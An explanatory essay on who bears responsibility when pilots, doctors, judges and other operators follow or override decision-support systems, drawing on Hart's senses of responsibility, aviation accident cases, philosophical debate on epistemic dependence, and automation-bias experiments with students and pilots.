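# Who is responsible when a professional follows or overrides a decision-support system

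## What does it mean to be responsible for a decision made with a machine's advice?

A decision-support system recommends, warns or scores, but a person formally makes the decision. Airliners carry systems that warn of fire or an imminent collision, hospitals run software that reads scans and suggests treatments, and judges in several American states see a computed risk score before they decide on parole or a sentence. The operator (a pilot, controller, doctor, judge or official) receives the output and then follows or overrides it. Law and professional custom mostly still treat the operator as the one who decided. Whether that is accurate or fair depends first on what "responsible" means, because the word covers several different relations between a person and an event.

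### From information to control

With decision support, unlike automation that acts by itself, nothing happens until a person acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, drawing on the computing ethicists Friedman and Kahn, distinguishes closed-loop systems, which make decisions and carry them out without human oversight, from open-loop systems, which only recommend a course of action that the user may decline. Friedman and Kahn favoured open-loop systems, partly because users who remain active decision-makers are less tempted to blame the computer.

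The two-way split is rather coarse. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a framework, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They reasoned that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. Their ten-level scale begins with a human who does everything unaided, and at the next level a computer offers a full set of alternatives. For questions of responsibility, a shorter scale that orders systems by how much force their output has over the operator is enough.

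Plain information is the weakest form of machine advice. A display that recommends nothing can still steer a decision, as one did in 1988 when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, recounts that investigators found no fault in the ship's software or hardware. But the display left out the rate at which the target was changing height, so controllers had to work it out during combat from readings taken at different times. They believed the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing away.

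A recommendation has more force because it names or implies a course of action, such as shutting down an engine or refusing a prisoner parole. The operator may decline it, at least formally. An instruction that the operator must obey is stronger still. The standard example in aviation is the resolution advisory, a collision-avoidance system's instruction to a pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. The pilot still moves the controls, but a rule has already determined what the pilot ought to do. The strongest form is control that the human cannot override, such as an alcohol lock that keeps a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Such a system no longer counts as decision support, because it gives no advice to follow or reject.

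Real systems do not always fit one level of the scale. Cummings describes how crews of the American Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution during the war in Iraq. The batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The crews could formally overrule the computer, but they were poorly trained, their displays were confusing and often incorrect, and their silence counted as consent. A person's formal position on the scale is therefore weak evidence of how much that person decided.

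### What "responsible" can mean

Discussions of responsibility usually start with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished four senses of the word in a 1967 essay, reprinted in his book *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). He illustrated them with a sea captain who drank throughout a voyage and lost his ship. The captain's post made him responsible for the safety of everyone aboard (role responsibility). He maintained that the winter storms were responsible for the loss (causal responsibility). Doctors considered him sane and therefore responsible for his actions (capacity responsibility), and the courts held him responsible, so he had to face punishment and pay compensation (liability responsibility).

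Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a post, such as that of pilot in command. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Porter, Ryan and colleagues divide it into tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and hold that a machine can have only tasks, since it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. They also propose that a reasonable duty should be clear, suit the context, be within the person's abilities given the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. A duty to take over instantly from an automated vehicle is unreasonable because a person cannot fulfil it.

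Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. Porter and colleagues ask only whether something was *a* cause, not whether it was the main one. Under the test they borrow from legal theory, a condition was a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. Storms, sensors and software can all be causes under this test, and several people can be causes of the same outcome.

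Liability means being legally bound to pay compensation or subject to punishment. It typically rests on fault, which Joel Feinberg broke into three parts: the act caused the harm, the act was faulty because it made harm inappropriately likely, and the harm was of the kind the act had made likely. But a manufacturer may owe compensation for a defective product without proof of fault, and an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong.

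Capacity responsibility covers the abilities a person needs before anyone can sensibly blame them. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds that Hart's argument centres on two of them, the cognitive capacity to understand the considerations relevant to an action and the volitional capacity to direct one's own behaviour. Porter and colleagues assume that the people in their framework have these capacities. That seems safe for pilots and doctors, since trained professionals normally have both, but a capable person may still lack the time or information to use them.

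Moral responsibility, which later writers usually list separately, means that it is appropriate to praise or blame a person for an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes it from having an obligation and from merely causing something. On its account, a person is morally responsible for an action if they stand in the right relation to it for others to hold them to account.

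Accountability is being required to explain and justify one's decision to others. It is easy to confuse with blame. In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, Gardner (2008) follows the philosopher J. R. Lucas in objecting that Hart and Feinberg focus too much on blame, when people often want someone who can answer why he or she acted. For Gardner, the basic form of responsibility is the ability to give such an answer, either as a justification (there were good reasons for the act) or as an excuse (there were not, but there were good reasons for being in the state that led to it). A doctor who can say only that the software recommended the dose has given some answer, though perhaps a weak one. The doctor can owe that answer even if nobody was harmed. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean deserving resentment or blame, which is closer to moral responsibility as defined above.

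Finally, felt responsibility is how much operators experience an outcome as their own doing. It is psychological and may not match the other kinds of responsibility. A driver can feel crushing guilt over an accident that no driver could have avoided, while an operator who believes the machine is in charge can feel very little responsibility for a careless decision.

Philosophers disagree about how these senses of responsibility depend on one another. One disagreement, which matters a good deal for aircraft, is whether a person can be responsible for something they did not help cause. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary for both liability and moral responsibility but never sufficient for either, which is why an accident investigator can trace causes without accusing anyone. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) points to forms of responsibility that rest on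 social expectation, like that of a captain for everything that happens on the ship. *What's my role?* (2024) likewise allows that a person can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. An employer who pays for an employee's negligence is a legal example. The general rule can still hold if the captain has a duty to answer for the ship but is not, strictly, to blame for what others did aboard it. That seems the better reading, but it requires treating accountability and moral responsibility as separate.

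### Three conditions for blame

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most analyses of moral responsibility share. The person must have had some causal influence on the outcome, been able to know and consider the likely consequences, and been free to act otherwise.

Advice can weaken the first condition because designers, maintainers and managers also contribute to the decision through the machine, which makes the operator's contribution harder to identify. It can weaken the second because the operator often cannot see how the system reached its output, and so cannot tell when to distrust it. It can weaken the third when rules, time pressure or an employer's expectations leave the operator no practical way to refuse it.

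Of the conditions for responsibility, computing affects the knowledge condition most ambiguously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites American judges who used risk scores without fully understanding how the probabilities were produced, partly because the method was proprietary. Operators may also worsen their own ignorance through automation bias, relying on a system's output instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. But advice also supplies knowledge, as when a fire detector reports on a place the pilot cannot see. Someone who receives a correct warning and carries on regardless can no longer use ignorance as an excuse, so the same device that may reduce the blame for following bad advice can increase the blame for overriding good advice.

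Influence, knowledge and freedom, the conditions for responsibility, come in degrees, so an operator may be only partly at fault. When nobody involved meets the conditions, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems unfair to blame anyone.

### An engine-fire warning

Suppose a twin-engine airliner is climbing after take-off. A warning system alerts the pilot that the left engine is on fire and should be shut down. The pilot cannot see the engine from the seat, but can check the temperature and vibration gauges or ask a member of the cabin crew to look out of a window. The advice is either right or wrong, and the pilot either follows or overrides it, which gives four cases.

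| | Pilot follows: shuts the engine down | Pilot overrides: keeps the engine running |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right: the engine is burning | The crew contains the fire and lands on one engine | The fire spreads although the pilot had a warning |
| Advice wrong: the engine is healthy | The aircraft loses a good engine and much of its safety margin | Both engines go on running normally |

When the warning comes, the pilot does not know which row of the table applies. Any sensible definition of the pilot's duty must therefore depend on what the pilot could find out in the time available, not on whether there was a fire.

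Suppose a pilot shuts down an engine because of a false warning, the remaining engine then fails, and passengers are hurt in a forced landing. The causes include the pilot's action, a faulty sensor, the technician's failure to notice the fault, and the failure of the second engine. If any one of these had been absent, the rest would probably not have been enough to cause the accident. The pilot had role responsibility for the safe conduct of the flight, the technician had a duty of maintenance, and the warning system had a task, which it failed to perform. The manufacturer may be liable to pay compensation for a defective product even if the pilot did everything correctly. If the pilot was negligent, the airline may have to pay even though no manager made the mistake.

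Moral responsibility depends on details that the table leaves out. If the procedure called for immediate action and no gauge reading conflicted with the warning, it is hard to see what the pilot did wrong, and any blame belongs to the people who knew about the sensor and left it in service. If the temperature was plainly normal and the pilot had half a minute to check it, the pilot fell short. In either case, an inquiry will expect the pilot to explain the decision, and "the warning sounded and nothing conflicted with it" may be a complete answer.

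The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum observed that when computers are involved in a harm, the programmer or designer is typically at fault, but the user typically causes it. The older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her argument. If responsibility requires one person to be both at fault and the cause of the harm, there may be no one responsible. Nissenbaum advised keeping accountability separate from the liability to compensate, so that paying the victims does not end the examination of what everyone did.

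Responsibility for overriding a correct warning depends partly on how reliable earlier warnings were. If the pilot ignores a fire light and the fire spreads, the pilot seems responsible in most senses, having had the duty and the information and chosen to keep the engine running. But suppose the same light had come on falsely six times that month and the airline knew. The pilot's position would then resemble that of an operator of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the operator had grown used to frequent cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patient safety, and so missed the one that mattered. The pilot still contributes causally to the fire's spread and still has the duty to deal with it. But the pilot had reason to doubt the light, and the managers who tolerated the false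 alarms bear part of the moral responsibility.

The two cases that end well raise the question of praise, which is also part of moral responsibility. A pilot who shuts down a burning engine has done the job properly, but the decisive information came from the detector, and the credit for that belongs to the people who designed and maintained it. A pilot who overrides a false warning after reading the gauges has contributed something the system could not. A pilot who overrides it out of habit, without checking the gauges, lands the aircraft just as safely but has still failed in the role, and because nobody was hurt, probably no one will ask about the decision.

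## Why would responsibility move if the human keeps the final say?

The pilot with the engine-fire warning could have left the engine running, but that freedom may not settle who is responsible. Someone could argue that it does, because a system that only advises cannot act, so what happens next is the operator's doing. Blay Whitby, a University of Sussex researcher who has written on aviation and machine ethics, once relied on a similar idea. His 2000 web page *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover* listed safeguards against machines gaining control and named "humans as final arbiters in decision making" as perhaps the most important. He added that such safeguards would not be infallible.

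An operator may keep the formal right to refuse advice but gradually lose the knowledge, time or motive to use it, until the advice is the decision in practice. The operator then seems to lose responsibility, but the machine is a poor candidate to take it on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Friedman and Kahn argued that computers cannot be moral agents because they lack intentionality, which in this debate means having genuine beliefs and purposes. That leaves other people, or nobody, to take on the responsibility. But responsibility is not a fixed quantity. The encyclopedia also cites the philosopher John Ladd, who pointed out that one person's being responsible does not mean that others are not. A designer can therefore become answerable for an accident without the pilot becoming any less so. An argument that responsibility has moved from pilot to designer must show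 both that the designer has become more answerable and that the pilot has become less so.

### Why aviation gave up "pilot error"

Aviation investigators have long looked beyond the last person to act, and Whitby (2001), in *Flying Lessons*, drew lessons from this for designers of computer interfaces. By his account, accident investigation shifted during the 1950s from attributing blame to preventing recurrence. A verdict of "pilot error" did little to prevent recurrence, because investigations that reached it stopped before finding out why the pilot had erred.

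Whitby's main example is an altimeter with three pointers, which pilots could easily misread by 1,000 or even 10,000 feet. By 1949, published measurements had shown how hard it was to read. Whitby argues that if investigators had filed the resulting accidents under "pilot error", they would never have recognised the instrument's part in them. Grouping similar accidents under a category such as "failure to monitor aircraft altitude" revealed the problem with the display. Later designs replaced it with one that included a digital readout.

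Whitby gives a second reason, which is that all accidents come from a collection of human errors. He calls this a credo of aviation. Apart from the pilot's error, there are those of managers, designers, maintenance staff, controllers and governments. He makes no exception for unforeseeable circumstances, because he counts a failure to foresee something as an error by the relevant people, which they can now correct.

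The change met resistance. Blaming a pilot is usually much cheaper than altering an aircraft, and everyone else connected with an accident has a motive to deny fault. Even pilots tend to say that they would never have done anything as stupid as a dead colleague did. Pilots who had rescued a dangerous situation were proud of it and resented having the near miss investigated. Since 1982, Britain has run a confidential programme through which pilots, controllers and engineers can report errors. Some airlines initially feared that it would interfere with their disciplinary procedures.

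None of this shows that pilots deserve less blame. Investigators stopped asking about blame because the answer did not help them prevent accidents, but a court or an employer may still need to ask. Whitby also uses "error" too broadly for the term to be useful in apportioning fault. A designer who could not have foreseen a failure has made an error in his sense, yet does not meet the knowledge condition for moral responsibility. His argument does support a wider view of causal responsibility, in which the operator is one of many people whose actions contributed to the accident. Whitby credits aviation's safety record mainly to this way of thinking, though he offers no comparison that would separate its effect from that of better aircraft.

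### The Toulouse test flight

In the accident Whitby examines most closely, a pilot was waiting for an automated system to act. According to Whitby, Airbus was testing a new A330 at its Toulouse base in June 1994 before delivering it to a customer, with the company's chief test pilot, Nick Warner, at the controls. The test simulated an engine failure immediately after take-off. This was tricky for a human pilot to handle, but the aircraft's flight management system was supposed to handle it automatically.

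The crew set the left engine to idle and waited as the aircraft lost speed. A function called pitch protection should have kept the aircraft climbing at a safe speed. But someone had earlier entered a target altitude of 2,000 feet, which switched the system from "speed reference" mode to "altitude acquire" mode, where pitch protection did not operate. Whitby writes that it is unclear whether Warner knew that the software worked this way. Warner realised too late that the automatic systems would not recover the aircraft, and when he took over manually, he could not recover it either.

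Whitby calls the accident a case of "mode confusion", in which a crew is mistaken about what state the automation is in. He suggests that software is especially hard to predict because its rules are arbitrary. A pilot who understands how aircraft fly can often work out what one will do next, but can't know that a protection is missing in one mode without having learned that specific fact. Some in the industry concluded that crews must learn the internal logic of the flight computers, which is expensive for airlines and unpopular with manufacturers.

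The flight management system was controlling the aircraft, so this was not strictly decision support, but the crew were in a similar position to an operator who has decided to trust a recommendation. They could step in, but held back because they expected the system to cope. Warner may not have known that the time to step in had come. If so, his final say was real but of little use to him. Whitby follows his own lesson and does not apportion blame, and a fair judgement would depend on what Airbus had told its crew about the mode. Finding out how a mode behaves is also part of a test pilot's job, so ignorance is a weaker excuse for a test pilot than for an airline crew that has only the manual and its training to go on.

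### When people accept a machine's judgement

In 2008 Whitby turned from cockpits to machines that give moral advice. By then developers had tried to introduce systems that advised on patient care, entitlement to social benefits and ethical questions facing medical staff. Such systems raise tangled questions, including whether a machine could make a moral judgement at all. Whitby proposed asking a clearer question instead, which was under what circumstances, if any, people would accept a moral judgement made by a machine. Alan Turing did something similar in 1950, when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a machine could pass as human in conversation. Whitby answered that people would accept such judgements in some circumstances, and he concluded that the practical moral problems were urgent.

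A system with no moral capacity can still acquire authority over people if they are disposed to accept what it tells them. Whitby acknowledged that people seldom choose freely and rationally which moral judgements to accept, because authority, social expectations and religion limit their choices. He also warned that computers appear free of prejudice but in practice reflect the prejudices of their designers. An official who defers to a benefits system because it seems impartial may therefore be unknowingly deferring to the people who wrote its rules. Whitby distinguished the fact that computers already make some of these decisions from the claim that they ought to.

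A post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics describes a speaker at a workshop on military robots who asked whether people would let another person make a moral decision for them, and then whether they would let a machine do it. The post says everyone already does this kind of "moral outsourcing" to other people. It also predicts that automated medical analyses will sometimes conflict with a doctor's recommendation and yet prove more accurate on average. A patient might then have good reason to want the doctor to defer. Deference is not in itself a moral failing, and whether it reduces responsibility must depend on why the person defers.

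Whitby's *On Computable Morality* (2011) separates whether people can build machine moral advisers from whether they should. The two questions overlap because some technical approaches may be better than others. Conventional rule-based systems, for instance, may produce more predictable output than other kinds of artificial intelligence. Predictability matters here, as it did at Toulouse, because the power to override a system is useful to an operator who can anticipate when it will fail.

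Institutions also affect whether having the final say is worth anything. Whitby (2015), in *Automating medicine the ethical way*, observed that aviation did not become safer and more efficient simply by building automation and requiring professionals to use it. For medicine, he recommends involving professionals at every stage in changes to operations and procedures, and he describes the negotiation over responsibility for errors in aviation as complex. If professions and employers negotiate responsibility in this way, the fact that a doctor made the final decision cannot by itself determine how they should divide it. Whitby considers it unresolved whether information technology professionals are ethically responsible for human errors that result from a poor interface.

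### How consultation turns into routine

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) considered the possibility that computers would some day serve as "full-fledged decision makers" on matters of human welfare, rather than only as tools for calculation or consultation. He allowed that, to a limited extent, they perhaps already did.

In 1992, Friedman and Kahn discussed APACHE, an intensive-care system whose advice could become hard to challenge. Suppose such a system forecasts patient survival more accurately, on average, than individual doctors do. The hospital starts to expect doctors to consult it. A doctor who disagrees with the forecast now has to explain why, whereas one who agrees does not. Junior staff learn to begin with the forecast and look for reasons to depart from it. After some years, a doctor who dissents seems to be setting one opinion against the accumulated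 experience of the profession. The software has not changed, and a person still makes the decision, which makes it an open-loop system in Friedman and Kahn's terms. But the staff have come to use it as if it were closed-loop.

This is a forecast about professional practice, and it needs evidence on how often doctors defer to wrong advice. The same caution applies to *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2018), in which Cave, Nyrup and colleagues describe a scenario where machines can reason ethically. The machines perform well at goals that people can easily understand, then begin to advise on harder matters. Once they have a track record, decision-makers from police officers to town planners delegate more and more to them. Because the benefits are real, people extend the machines' work to problems beyond human understanding. By then, Cave and colleagues write, the humans would be well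 on the way to abdicating moral responsibility.

Cave and colleagues add a reason why the process may be hard to reverse. Automation corrects an incompetent person's mistakes, so nobody notices the incompetence, and it lets a competent person's skills fade from lack of practice. It also tends to fail in unusual or complicated situations, so people must make the hardest decisions when they are poorly prepared, possibly with very little time. They apply this to moral judgement because it is also a skill that people learn and practise. A nurse who has always relied on a system to decide when to press a reluctant patient to take medicine may never develop the sensitivity to decide it alone.

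Fear of penalties can lead people to defer to a system sooner than habit does. At a forum whose proceedings the National Academies published, a speaker asked whether doctors should be able to override a machine's diagnosis, or pilots an autopilot, and remarked, "It is a huge risk to override a machine and then be wrong." If operators expect an employer or a court to blame them more for overriding good advice than for following bad advice, they have a reason to follow advice they doubt, whether or not it is sound.

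K. Cass's 1996 philosophical analysis of expert systems, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps to sort these pressures by the conditions of knowledge and freedom. A user who is an expert in the field can evaluate the system's advice critically. Either a policy that demands obedience whatever the user thinks or missing information about the context can undermine that user's responsibility. A long record of good advice is neither of these, so on Cass's view a doctor who stops checking merely because the system is usually right has not obviously lost any responsibility. A novice cannot evaluate the advice and has the more modest duty of using the system's help and explanation features to compensate for ignorance.

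### Handing over work without giving up oversight

If people may rightly rely on a good system, they need a way to distinguish relying on it from surrendering their judgment to it. In *Computers in control*, Kuflik (1999) asks whether giving computers control is a "rational transfer of authority" or an "irresponsible abdication of autonomy". He separates six senses of responsibility. Several match Hart's, but Kuflik adds oversight responsibility, the duty to watch over work handed to someone or something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers how much of a task people may responsibly give to a computer without keeping that duty. He concludes that they should not give up oversight altogether, because computers can go grossly wrong.

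A person can oversee a system without judging every recommendation afresh. Kuflik distinguishes the ability to override a computer in a particular case from the ability to do so through periodic review, and uses people's relationships with human experts, such as their doctors, as a guide to balancing the two. Most patients do not check each prescription against the medical literature, but they can notice over several months that a treatment is not working, ask for a second opinion or change doctors.

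A doctor who always follows APACHE has not necessarily abdicated responsibility. The hospital might compare the system's forecasts with outcomes each year and be ready to withdraw it if it performed badly. Whoever conducts that review would then do much of the oversight, so the doctor's share of responsibility might well be smaller, but it would have moved through a deliberate and visible arrangement. If nobody conducts the review, each doctor may assume that somebody else is checking the system.

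Periodic review has limits where a single failure can kill, as on a passenger flight, because the review may come too late. Ladd held that people must remain able to intervene and take back control wherever a computer error might lead to disaster. But in a screening programme that sends doubtful scans to a second reader, a regular audit may catch more errors than a tired doctor who could in theory reject any result.

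Kuflik has another objection to handing over decisions, which would hold even if the computer were more reliable than any person. Some tasks, such as choosing a gift for a friend, are inappropriate for anyone else to do for us. More generally, he argues that there is a limit to how much of our lives anyone or anything else can appropriately live for us. Parole decisions are not personal in that way, but they do involve a choice of values. Moor thought that people should settle empirically, case by case, which decisions computers are competent to make, except for decisions about basic goals and values. A risk score can estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, but not how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison. A parole board that treats a high score as the decision leaves that choice to the designers who set the threshold.

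### Users with no grounds of their own for dissent

Jeroen van den Hoven, a Dutch philosopher of technology, has made the most direct case that a user can lose moral responsibility while still performing the act. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, he calls the improvement of human reasoning and decision-making by computers "epistemic empowerment". But he has also argued that some users become "epistemically enslaved" to a system. *How to be a responsible slave* (Rooksby, 2009) reconstructs and criticises that argument, which has two parts.

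The user must be epistemically dependent, meaning that the user has good reason to think the system knows whether something is true but cannot assess its truth independently. Most people stand in this relation to physicists on the theory of relativity. The user must also work in what van den Hoven calls an epistemic niche, which has four features:

- nobody can monitor everything that the computers are doing;
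- the user has to decide quickly and cannot get outside expertise;
- the computers may contain errors, including some that no test would reveal;
- as a result, the user cannot question the system as one would question a human expert to find out whether to trust them.

Van den Hoven concludes that it would be wrong to hold these users morally responsible for a disaster that results from a system error, even though they helped to cause it. He argues that people cannot simply choose what to believe, and that these users have been trained to take the system's picture of the world as accurate, so they have no choice but to believe its output. Because they do not know the grounds for what they believe, he says, they lack intellectual autonomy. They cannot work out for themselves what to do or fully justify it to others, and both abilities are part of moral autonomy.

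Rooksby first objects that the condition is too common to excuse so much. People depend on mechanics, the makers of power tools and their own glasses without being able to verify any of them, and still regard themselves as responsible for what they do. But she concedes that dependence does not by itself involve pressure to decide at once, which air traffic controllers often face and people choosing a mechanic seldom do. Van den Hoven could therefore accept that dependence is everywhere and keep his excuse for people under that pressure.

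Her argument against the claim that the system compels belief is stronger. Following the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, she separates believing something, which means feeling that it is true, from accepting it, which means deciding to use it as a premise. Suppose a controller sees an aircraft heading for a runway while the information system shows the runway as clear. The controller may still believe that the runway is occupied, yet accept that it is clear because the system is generally more reliable, and act accordingly. Whether this is reasonable depends on how the two sources compare in that case. But the controller has chosen to defer, and the available defence is that doing so was rational in the circumstances. This is the kind of justification Gardner had in mind, and only someone still answerable for the decision can offer it.

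Her remaining objection concerns what users do with information once they have accepted it. Van den Hoven had discussed a case in which French police officers shot and killed the driver of a car that a computer had wrongly listed as stolen. Rooksby grants that the officers could not have checked the listing. But the computer had not recommended any action, and she assumes that the officers had less deadly options. She therefore considers them answerable for the shooting, even if they could not be held responsible for the false belief. She adopts Ronald Milo's account, on which ignorance excuses an act only if the person could not reasonably have been expected to avoid the ignorance and, given that ignorance, could not have avoided the act.

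This reply works best for systems that only provide information. When a system lists a car as stolen, the operator still has to decide whether to follow it, stop it or call for help. When a system recommends shutting down the left engine, the operator has much less left to decide, because accepting the advice is nearly the same as deciding what to do. Rooksby recognises that when a system gives orders, there may be no reasonable alternative to obeying. Her argument for keeping responsibility with the operator is therefore weakest when the system's output most strongly influences what the operator does.

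### Choosing to rely

For Van den Hoven, users' enslavement to a system is at best a partial excuse. According to Rooksby, he held that anyone with a task also has a "meta-task responsibility", an obligation to ensure that conditions allow them to do the task without causing harm. Users who cannot question a system at the critical moment could have asked beforehand whether they ought to be working with it.

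In Hart's example, a sea captain is too drunk to handle his ship in a storm, but his incapacity does not excuse him because he chose to drink. An experienced doctor who adopts a diagnostic program, never looks at its error rates and gradually stops examining patients is in a somewhat similar position. By the time the program makes a serious mistake, the doctor may be unable to detect it. That inability results from earlier choices, and the doctor is responsible for them.

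But most operators did not choose the system they use. An airline buys the aircraft, a hospital buys the software, and a court's administrators may adopt a risk score before a particular judge is appointed. Rooksby tests van den Hoven's principle by starting with a man whose only task is to feed his dog. He can make sure that his Saturdays are free, that he knows which bus goes to the butcher's and that the shop has meat. An employee in a large organisation depends on colleagues and computers that no individual can supervise this way. Even specialists cannot guarantee that a complex system is free of bugs, and an employee who hired one could not judge the specialist's report. The employee also cannot always tell which information the computer generated and which a superior entered, so full meta-task responsibility would make a junior official responsible for detecting false information supplied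 by the boss.

Rooksby concludes that the duty to make the work safe falls first on the group, which should then assign it according to what produces good results and what is fair. She admits that this may leave no obvious individual to answer for a disaster. But individuals keep some of the duty. They are responsible for their own competence, and few work under pressure all day. In quieter hours they can think about how the system behaves and report anything odd, if the organisation gives them time, training and a safe channel for complaints. The British confidential reporting programme that Whitby praised gives aviation staff such a channel.

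An operator is not necessarily less responsible because a system is hard to override. It depends on why overriding is hard. If the system has an excellent record and nothing contradicts its advice, the operator is right to follow it. Should the advice prove wrong, the operator deserves little or no blame, but still made the decision and can fully explain it. If overriding is hard because the operator stopped paying attention, the difficulty is the operator's own doing and excuses very little. But if management punishes dissent or withholds information the operator needs, the operator acts less freely or less knowingly, and the managers who created those conditions have taken on responsibility.

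## How often do people follow wrong advice, and why?

Friedman and Kahn predicted in 1992 that hospital staff would drift from consulting a system to obeying it. Their forecast assumes that trained people defer to a system even when it is wrong. That same year, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested a similar assumption on pilots. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly directed the pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of them did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine.

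A commission error is acting on wrong advice although other available information contradicts it, such as shutting down a healthy engine because a system advised it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Researchers treat both as signs of automation bias, but only where better information was within reach. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that a pilot who follows a navigation instruction may be showing automation bias if there are visible discrepancies on the flight instruments, but not if nothing contradicts the instruction.

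Measuring the bias also requires a baseline. In the 1992 study, a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist chose the wrong engine, so the automated checklist probably caused about two-thirds of the errors among the pilots who used it.

### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 undergraduates do a task on computers, some with an automated aid and others, as a baseline, without one. Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this research. Each student completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map and another whenever a gauge moved into its red zone.

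Half the students had an aid that announced these events and gave directives for responding to them. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive for another six. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them the map and gauges were always accurate. Anyone who noticed a conflict therefore had a clear reason to trust the map and gauges over the aid.

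Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41%), while students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same events (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives (65%). Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the students without it. They averaged about eleven more correct responses than the unaided students on the 88 events the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the twelve it got wrong. If students had kept reacting the same way, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on about one event in five, though they would probably have grown wary before then.

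The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but these totals show that this was true only of the events on which the aid failed, not of the whole task. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. The experiment shows that an aid can introduce errors that people would hardly ever make alone, but it gives no reason to think that pilots would be safer without one.

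The students had practised for ten minutes and faced no consequences for mistakes. Professionals might check more carefully, or they might check less after years with equipment that almost always works. A 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick tested pilots of "glass cockpit" airliners, whose instruments are computer displays. In a simulator, the pilots encountered failures that the automation did not announce, as well as a false engine-fire warning. They too made automation-related errors, and according to Jovchevski and colleagues, the experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than the inexperienced ones.

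The pilots' explanations of their decisions were also unreliable, because pilots tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been present. A pilot who shuts down an engine because of a false warning might therefore sincerely tell an inquiry that other signs of fire confirmed it. An investigator would need recorded instrument readings to check whether those signs were present.

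### Adding a second person

Airliners carry two pilots, and each is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested whether a second person also helps catch an aid's mistakes. They used the same simulation, with four flights instead of eight, and had 48 of the 144 students work alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while doing two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

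The pairs did no better than the individuals. On average across all conditions, crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives (54%). Almost 80% followed at least two. Of the remedies the researchers tried, only training that explained automation bias helped, and it reduced only commission errors (following wrong directives).

The researchers had reasons to expect either result. Two people have twice the chance of noticing a problem, and people often perform familiar tasks better when others are present. But people also tend to make less effort in a group. In an earlier study that Skitka cites, members of three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when they had to spot brief flashes on a screen. These effects may have cancelled out. The multiplication problems may also have kept the second student too busy to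 help much. And a comparison of 48 pairs with 48 individuals could miss a modest benefit. A parallel NASA experiment found that automation bias persisted among professional pilots working in pairs, but it had no solo pilots for comparison. An airline cannot assume that a second pilot will catch the bad advice that the first accepts.

### Why people defer

Mosier and colleagues (1998) explained automation bias as a mental shortcut. People generally avoid thinking harder than they need to, and when an aid is usually right, checking it usually turns up no error. On this account, an operator can defer to the aid without having any particular respect for it.

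The 1999 experiment only partly fits this explanation. Students with the aid rated the task just as difficult as the other students did, reported just as much effort, and did no better at the joystick task. If the aid saved them mental work, they did not notice it or put the spare capacity into flying.

A rival explanation is that operators treat the machine as an authority and trust it more than its record justifies. If the students did this, they did it while underestimating the aid's accuracy. On average, they thought it announced about 81% of events and gave correct directives about 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%, yet they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong directives.

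The students' attitudes to the aid did matter, though. Those who believed that it made them more accurate followed more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.59). Students who thought the aid gave bad directives more often tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44, although Skitka's commentary on her table interprets it the other way). The students answered these questions after the flights, so relying heavily on the aid may have led some of them to form a favourable opinion of it.

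People may follow wrong advice because they believe in the authority of computers or because they give the task too little attention and effort, depending on the conditions. Jovchevski and colleagues describe earlier work by Skitka in which all the relevant information was easy to see, and belief in the authority of computers strongly predicted whether people would comply with a recommendation that contradicted the evidence. Skitka's group found that attention and effort matter more than beliefs about computers when people have to look for the information.

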